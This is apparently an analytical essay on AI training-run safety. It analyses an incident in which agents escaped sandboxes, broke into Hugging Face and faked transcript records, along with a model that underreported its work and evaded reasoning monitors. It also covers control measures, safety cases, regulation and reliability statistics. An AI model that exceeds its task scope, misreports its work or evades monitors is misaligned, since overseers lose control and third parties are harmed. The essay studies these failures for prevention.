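OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. After studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags, without breaking into Hugging Face.

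OpenAI's own blog post also describes this mistaken belief, so the accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The independent account by Wijk and colleagues has weaknesses too. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

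Calling such agents "rogue" is also open to objection, because the word blames the model and suggests that it escaped from a sound system. But OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour in training, connected the sandboxes to a shared service, switched off its usual safeguards and let the run continue after a warning. On this view, the intrusion was an engineering and management failure, and the requirements should fall mainly on the company.

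This is largely right about the remedies, but the model's behaviour also matters. The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope before doing it anyway. One hesitated, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. If the same model can refuse in one run and attack in another, training might make refusal more common.

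Each diagnosis leads to a different requirement:

| Diagnosis | Requirement | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents wanted the solutions | Solutions are out of reach, and training penalises looking them up | Plant fake answer files and count the agents that open them |
| Agents wanted to get past the scorer | Agents know how scoring works and can earn credit for reporting an impossible task | Give agents the flag but no legitimate way to get it, and count honest reports |
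| The company left a way out and ignored warnings | Independent barriers, and a named person who must stop the run | Stage an escape without telling the staff on call |

The choice of diagnosis matters because a fix for one problem can make another worse. Having the scorer read transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating would be an obvious fix if agents only wanted solutions. But these agents already believed such a check existed, and that belief led them to research ways to falsify their transcripts. Developers therefore need records that agents can't alter before they add a transcript check.

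The two accounts don't fully agree on whether OpenAI had such records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The faked calls were all small, obvious experiments, and the transcripts may differ from those logs. Even so, OpenAI should test the claim that agents cannot change the record.

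### From findings to requirements

OpenAI has announced changes on all three branches. The table pairs its main findings with those changes. The requirements in the last column are invented examples of what a testable version could look like.

| Finding | OpenAI's change | Testable requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board | Graders that reward agents for spotting a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely | Agents stop and report in at least 95% of 200 deliberately broken tasks, and solve as many sound ones as before |
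| Training rewarded probing | Reward models that discourage out-of-scope actions | In a weekly sample of 1,000 high-scoring runs, no out-of-scope action raises the score |
| Probing increased during a training run | Thresholds for containing a run, correcting it or changing the next one | The run pauses if serious probing reaches twice its starting rate |
| One shared service led out of the sandboxes | Virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation | Testers who control either layer still can't reach the internet |
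| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests | Monitoring of reasoning, with a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes | In 20 staged escapes, a person receives every alert within 30 minutes |
| Staff let the run of 27 June continue | Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In a surprise drill, the person on call stops the run without asking anyone |

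The requirement on solvable tasks is hard to meet. Developers can't simply remove every impossible task, because a test of a model's limits needs some tasks that no model has solved, and it can take expert work to show that a particular weakness can't be exploited. Giving agents credit for stopping avoids this problem, but they may then learn to declare difficult tasks impossible, so the requirement also covers sound tasks.

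Penalising out-of-scope actions could teach a model to hide them. Training GPT-5 against sycophancy raised the same concern. The agents' reasoning was useful evidence in July because they wrote openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If OpenAI began to base rewards on what its monitors found in that reasoning, its models might stop writing about cheating but continue to cheat.

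OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds at which it would interrupt a training run. A threshold could have helped in this case, because the records later showed a rise in probing. But OpenAI found that rise with improved monitors that were already set up to look for it, and a threshold works only for behaviour that someone has decided to count.

The time limits also need checking against the speed of the attack. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI plans to review agents' activity at least every 30 minutes. If the alert then takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, agents could have an hour and a half before anyone stops them. That is shorter than the 13 hours they needed to spread through Hugging Face, but longer than the 26 minutes that passed on 11 July between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the appearance of its live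 credentials on the message board. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for cases where staff don't respond, and eventually for all severe cases.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI reports that the system prompts and surrounding software its customers get can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so if that reduction carried over, about seven would still have taken part. In the actual attack, a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

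### The replay and a second escape

OpenAI later tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July, and published the results in a post on 29 October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

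The replay supports the requirement for fast alerts, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI ran the replay itself and, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out, has published no independent validation. OpenAI had also studied this incident closely while improving its monitors, so the replay wasn't a held-out test.

It is also unclear which escape the replay counted from. According to OpenAI's timeline, after the rebuild agents first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. If "more than 30 hours" is close to the real figure, the replay counted from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July. In that case, the published results don't show whether the monitors would have caught the 8 July escape.

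A replay can test the alert but not how someone will respond to it. In June, OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but the person who received it still had to decide whether to stop the run.

A real escape in September 2026 tested both. During a training run, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

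This is stronger evidence than the replay because nobody had scripted the escape. The monitors and staff cut branch C of the fault tree, but branches A and B were still intact. Two months after the July intrusion, a model again left the scope of its task, and a supposedly isolated environment again had a way out. OpenAI had promised several independent layers of protection, and this time the outcome depended on the last one.

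The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research found other flaws in the monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its customers' safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting incidents internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. More reports could mean more failures or just better reporting, so a count of incidents can't show whether the remedies are working.

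### The records an investigation needs

Wijk and colleagues had far more evidence than Leveson and Turner had for the Therac-25, but they still lacked several records that would help trace the failure to its causes.

| Record | What it helps establish | What the outside investigators had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcripts, including reasoning | What each agent did and the reasons it wrote down | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
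| The time of each action | Which agent influenced which | Only approximate start and end times for each run, so they had to estimate the rest |
| Messages between agents | How the attack spread | Most of those from 8 July onwards; the rebuild had cleared the earlier board |
| A copy of the model to run safely | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what triggers it | None; OpenAI had locked the internal model away, even from its own researchers |
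| Training runs and rewards | Where the behaviour came from | Outside the agreed scope |
| Alerts and the decisions that followed | Why nobody stopped the run | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two rows matter most for requirements. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training in May and the recognition on 19–20 July, so its account of the rewards and of its staff's decisions has no independent check. The missing model is a harder problem, because locking it away was a sensible precaution. But physicists at the University of Chicago and in Tyler understood the radiation machines' faults only by reproducing them, and an investigator would need a secure way to reproduce a model's faults.

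Before METR began work on this investigation, it had called for a wider kind. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

Outside assessors may now get some of that access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including the AI safety organisations METR and Apollo Research. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can see saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information,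 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

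## Safety cases and legal duties: requirements before a training run

The outside assessors that OpenAI let in from November 2026 have specific claims to check. According to thezvi, Apollo Research has four: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI describes this work as complementing its safety cases.

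A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI now uses safety cases to help decide whether a frontier training run can go ahead.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

Hazard analysis identifies the claims that need proof. In the fault tree for the Hugging Face intrusion, one cause was a shared service that provided a route out of the sandboxes. Negating that cause gives the requirement that agents have no route to the internet. The developer then has to show that a particular training run meets this requirement. The table gives an invented example.

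| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Agents in training can reach other companies' systems |
| Claim | Agents in this run can't reach the live internet |
| Argument | Two separate barriers block every known route, so either can fail without letting agents out |
| Evidence | Tests of each barrier, and attempts by skilled attackers to get through |
| Assumptions | The attackers are at least as skilled as the model will be by the end of the run; the barriers share no weakness; nobody changes the network |

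The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for leaving this step out. The framework attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, so a reader can't tell whether the tests cover the whole claim.

Assumptions need particular care in training because the model becomes more capable as the run goes on, so a barrier that works in the first week may fail by the sixth.

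OpenAI has published some evidence for a claim like the one in the table. After an escape in September, it had teams of agents attack its training environment. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the agents found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long the data took to load.

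This supports a narrower claim than the one in the table, because it doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The safety case therefore has to assume that the monitors work, and that assumption needs evidence too. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research found that the monitoring in place in July had a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

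### OpenAI's rules of September 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September. It covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which the Hugging Face agents earned rewards for bypassing limits. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describe the main rules. The last column of the table illustrates what a reviewer could ask to see.

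| Rule | Danger | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and AI agents review training data, and graders penalise cheating | Training rewards cheating | A sample of high-scoring runs, checked by hand |
| Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning | The model learns to hide its plans | Records of what each grader received |
| Transcripts go into write-once storage | Someone, or an agent, alters the record | A failed attempt to change a stored transcript |
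| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Harm continues while staff are asleep or busy | A test alert that staff deliberately ignore |
| Several senior managers can each veto a run | Pressure to start outweighs the doubts | Signed decisions, including refusals |
| Staff can find every later use of a misaligned model | Its outputs pass the fault to other models | A full list for one old model, checked independently |

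The rule on graders makes some cheating harder to detect. A grader that can't read "I'll copy the answer" in the reasoning has to detect the copying from the model's actions, which may look innocent. OpenAI accepts this to avoid training the model to hide its plans. Monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as their findings don't affect the reward. A developer that discarded every run with suspicious reasoning could accidentally create much the same pressure to hide plans.

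The automatic pause deals with silence, which wasn't the problem on 27 June, so it needs to work alongside the earlier 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

The veto goes to people such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggests also giving it to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold the managers responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it could also give them a reason to call an incident minor.

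Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level above which the model cannot progress further. This rule comes close to a pass mark, which earlier repairs lacked. Without it, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce misleadingly reassuring evidence for its safety case.

### Tracing a bad model's outputs forwards

Most traces in safety engineering work backwards from a failure to its cause. The rule about later uses of a misaligned model calls for a forward trace, from a model the developer already knows is misaligned to everything it has affected. A car maker does the same when it finds a faulty batch of brake hoses and has to look up which cars have them.

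Models affect each other mainly by writing training examples and by grading other models' answers. An invented record could look like this:

| Link | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Fault found | Model A learned to bypass limits on its tasks |
| Direct uses | A wrote 40,000 fine-tuning examples and graded two training runs |
| Models affected | B and C learned from the examples; D and E came from the graded runs |
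| Further uses | C is now writing examples for F |
| Action | Stop using C's examples, remove A's, regrade the two runs, and test B to F for the same fault |

The record would have helped when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins in its answers. OpenAI found references to goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data only after the model had started training. With a forward trace, staff could have traced the faulty reward directly to the models whose answers it had shaped, and then to the data.

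The developer has to create the record before anyone finds the fault, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Even with the record, deleting A's examples leaves B's weights unchanged, so the developer may have to retrain B from a version saved before it was trained on them. thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes this ability to roll a model back.

### What was in force by November

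OpenAI had begun to carry out the September rules, but they were still partly a plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes practices already in use. A model passes through three stages and needs a safety review before it enters the next one.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
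| Internal deployment | With OpenAI's employees, who can give it wider access to the internet and company systems | The model's own alignment, system controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | Increasingly, alignment and system controls |

The order reflects how much OpenAI knows about the model. During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave, so it restricts what the model can access. By the time the model is useful to employees, many of those restrictions would stop it from doing its job.

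Agents in training still need to practise browsing, so OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages. It resumed frontier training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and plans to keep training off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget points out in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company didn't describe the improved safeguards, so there is no published condition for ending the restriction.

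OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. It sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch. Stopping now takes much less time than noticing a problem and deciding to act. In the September escape, about 18 minutes passed before a person began to review the alert.

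OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. That duty starts only when a model crosses the threshold. The newer reviews apply at every stage, so they are better suited to hazards that can arise in weaker models, such as a badly designed reward.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

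OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest sign that a review could stop a release. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it was better at finishing its work. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

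In April 2025 OpenAI had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. This time poor results on alignment tests outweighed better performance. However, OpenAI's chief executive called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen to a dangerous model that customers wanted.

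The reports also give no score or limit for the bar that the model missed, which makes OpenAI's next release hard to judge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI released it, and its dishonesty may well have been milder than GPT-6.1's, but outsiders can't check that against an unpublished limit.

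OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of GPT-6.1's regression and to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If the cause was in the base model, the later versions would share it, so the investigation should come before the further training.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers also include safety cases in their published frameworks, mostly tied to capability thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind promised to prepare a response plan if a model reached an alert threshold, with the plan reviewed by bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording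 shows its approach but may not describe its current duties.

Feakins and colleagues compare such thresholds to the safety integrity levels used in other industries. Engineers in those industries assess a risk, work out how much they must reduce it, and choose a level that requires that much reduction. Industry standards usually define the levels, but AI developers define their own, so "critical" may not mean the same thing at two companies.

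The 2025 commitments also do not specify how to check a grader or who can stop a run. OpenAI's September rules are more specific about training, although a detailed list of practices is not necessarily safer than a short one that a company follows.

### The EU's code and California's law

Two sets of public rules now cover frontier AI developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53, signed that September, binds developers of frontier models directly.

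| | EU code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk analysis | Model how each systemic risk could come about, with methods that are at least state of the art | Large developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Causes | A root-cause analysis, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed | A short, plain description of the incident |
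| Hazard log required? | No | No |
| Named method required? | No | No |

Neither rule therefore requires a developer to use FMEA, a fault tree or STPA. Nor does either rule require the developer of a language model to keep a hazard log, although a company that sells English surgeries a note-writing product containing that model must keep one.

One reason to leave the method open is that the best one for AI may not exist yet. Another is that a company forced to complete an FMEA might fill in the form without thinking. But "state of the art" is hard to enforce when experts disagree about what it is. A required log would at least let a regulator see whether the developer knew about a hazard before an incident.

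The code comes closer to requiring a safety case. Before a model goes on the market, the developer has to justify in writing why its risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification and conditions are much like a safety case's argument and assumptions. During development, the developer must also run lighter evaluations at chosen points and must not continue if the risks are unacceptable. SB 53 focuses on decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither requires a developer to submit a full safety case before starting a training run.

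OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match both sets of rules. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might evade oversight. The September rules for training therefore go beyond what the company presents as legal compliance.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Apart from catastrophic harm, it covers death or injury from loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion that exposes private code but injures nobody might not count. The EU code's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an event better.

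### What safety engineers find missing

Writing in March 2026, before OpenAI's rules, Feakins and colleagues mainly criticized AI safety cases for coming too late. Most of the cases they examined argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of a much longer safety argument.

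The criticism is slightly unfair to some of the earlier work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and defined development to include training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge such passages but find them thin. OpenAI's rules partly answer the criticism, because reviewers see the tasks, graders and barriers before the run starts.

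A separate safety case for each training stage can miss causes that cross between stages. Claude's blackmail, for example, appeared when gaps in safety training left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. Developers writing a safety case for reinforcement learning alone might have found nothing wrong with the rewards. OpenAI's reviews between stages could catch such problems, provided reviewers can reopen conclusions from earlier stages.

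OpenAI has responded to the demand for rigour by calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This is a fair reason for weak numerical estimates but not for missing records, since a developer can keep a hazard log for a system it only partly understands. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish evaluations and system cards. But a system card describes one model at one time, so someone would still have to track each hazard from one model to the next.

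It is harder to decide where the limits should come from. In older industries, engineers can derive many requirements from established standards. Frontier AI has few such standards, which Feakins and colleagues count among the greatest difficulties for its safety cases. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay of 30 November, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which makes GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement at evading monitors more awkward.

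Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British regulators often use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The usual calculation multiplies probability by severity, which gives little guidance if the harm is human extinction. Even smaller harms may fall on someone other than the company that accepts the risk of a training run. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that before a lab trains a model, it should guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses, and that if this is difficult, that is the lab's problem. thezvi would allow some expected interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it.

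A team may also write a document to justify a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases for their effect on people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected during development. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. These should help if the people with a veto read them before deciding.

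### Tens of thousands of incidents

A safety case also has to change when something goes wrong, and that requires time to investigate the cause. By late September 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of possible incidents to review. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, and thezvi connects the request with this backlog. California's later lawsuit cited 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while OpenAI's September disclosure described six. The counts differ so much partly because monitor flags, confirmed incidents and published incidents are different things.

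OpenAI sorts suspected incidents into three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. It publishes those that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Those needing a larger investigation can take longer and have no fixed deadline.

The September rule that monitors should miss very little leads to many flags. Suppose a company runs a million training episodes a week and 1,000 of them contain a serious unauthorised action. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 950 real alerts and 9,990 false ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, or the full working week of 45 people, not including the time needed to find causes.

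Business Today describes how OpenAI reduces this work. Probes of the model's internal activity flag suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read whole transcripts before deciding whether a person is needed. This approach depends on models detecting misbehaviour by similar models, which creates another possible common-cause failure.

thezvi wants OpenAI to count any attempt or intention to misbehave as an incident, even if a barrier stops it, which would increase the number of incidents to investigate. This makes sense for tracing causes, because the Therac-20's blown fuses were harmless but were evidence of the fault that killed people on the Therac-25. Investigating every attempt separately would be unmanageable, but a hazard log can group them, so that a thousand attempts to get round the same network block share one row, one investigation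 and one repair.

The company also needs to check the cases it closes without investigation. If it closed 20,000 cases, reviewed 300 of them at random and found nothing serious, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed cases were serious. The closed cases could still include almost 200 serious incidents.

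## How learned software differs from hardware

If a random check of 300 cases finds no failures, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whether the cases are kettle cutouts, clinical notes or closed incidents. This claim holds only if the tested cases resemble real use and the product doesn't change afterwards. Engineers who combine safeguards also need them to fail independently. Hardware often meets these conditions, but trained models usually don't.

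### Where a failure rate comes from

A relay maker can estimate a new relay's failure rate from the relays it has already sold, because they came off the same production line and wear out in similar ways. But software faults, like those in the Therac-25, are in every copy from the start. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the randomness in software failures comes from the inputs a program happens to receive. A program's failure rate can therefore rise when its users change, even if the program stays the same.

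This makes some published figures for AI hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while tests of jailbreaks on AI models have reported success rates in the tens of percent. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the jailbreak rate applies only to people who attempt one. If one user in 10,000 tries and a fifth of those who try succeed, then one user in 50,000 succeeds. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those users can do with the answers.

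If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure.

| Claim | Clean trials needed | Checking time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
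| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The trials in the last row would take one person about 28 years of work. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 300,000 to roughly 474,000. An automatic judge is much cheaper, but if it misses a fifth of the failures, supporting the same claim takes 375,000 trials with no detected failures.

The trials also have to be independent and drawn from real use. SMIRK's testers had 208,884 images, but these showed only three simulated pedestrians, so the results provide little evidence of how the detector would handle a fourth. Field records have a similar problem, because failures tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues found that the monthly number of times Waymo's cars left autonomous mode varied about twice as much as it would have if the events were independent. After allowing for this clustering, they could no longer distinguish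 the slight apparent improvement in Waymo's rate from no change.

### Ten billion hours of testing

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in systems such as flight controls, where the requirement may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

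Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

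Software engineers disagree about how much this matters. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measurement isn't always practical but shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. He warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For most AI products, it is useful to test for much higher failure rates than those required of aircraft. A company can test whether a note-writing model omits a medicine in more than 1% of notes, even if it can't test for one in a billion.

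Retraining a model also weakens an earlier test result, as does a supplier's update to a clinical note-writer. Pan and colleagues say the same of changes to a model's tools or the documents it searches. They want developers to record every change, even to a prompt, and retest whatever it could affect. Developers can rarely argue that earlier tests still hold after a change to a model. A kettle maker that changes the colour of the handle can argue that its cutout tests still hold, because nothing connects the handle to the cutout.

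Developers can save some work by running the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs and having people check only the answers that differ in substance. But they can rely on the unchanged answers only if the original check was sound.

### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Engineers usually show that a system has a very low failure rate by combining parts, as in the kettle's AND gate, and multiplying the parts' failure probabilities, rather than by testing one part. Butler and Finelli describe a software equivalent in which three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs and a vote decides the output. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but if their failures are not independent, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as 1%.

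This use of separately written versions is called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested its main assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

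Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The statistics in the paper imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

People working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. These shared mistakes did not come from copying, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

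Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Their original claim was limited to one small program. They concluded only that the usual calculations overestimate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the same specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

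Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each, because at least two of their programs made the same mistake and formed a majority.

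### How alike are different models?

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that both got wrong. The actual rate was 60%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

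Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using the two best models on the market may therefore be a poor way to get two independent answers.

This affects any test in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, the latter because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as correct. Checking a sample of grades by hand against known answers shows how large the error is for each pair of judge and model.

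Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit is achieved in practice. They tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

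### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

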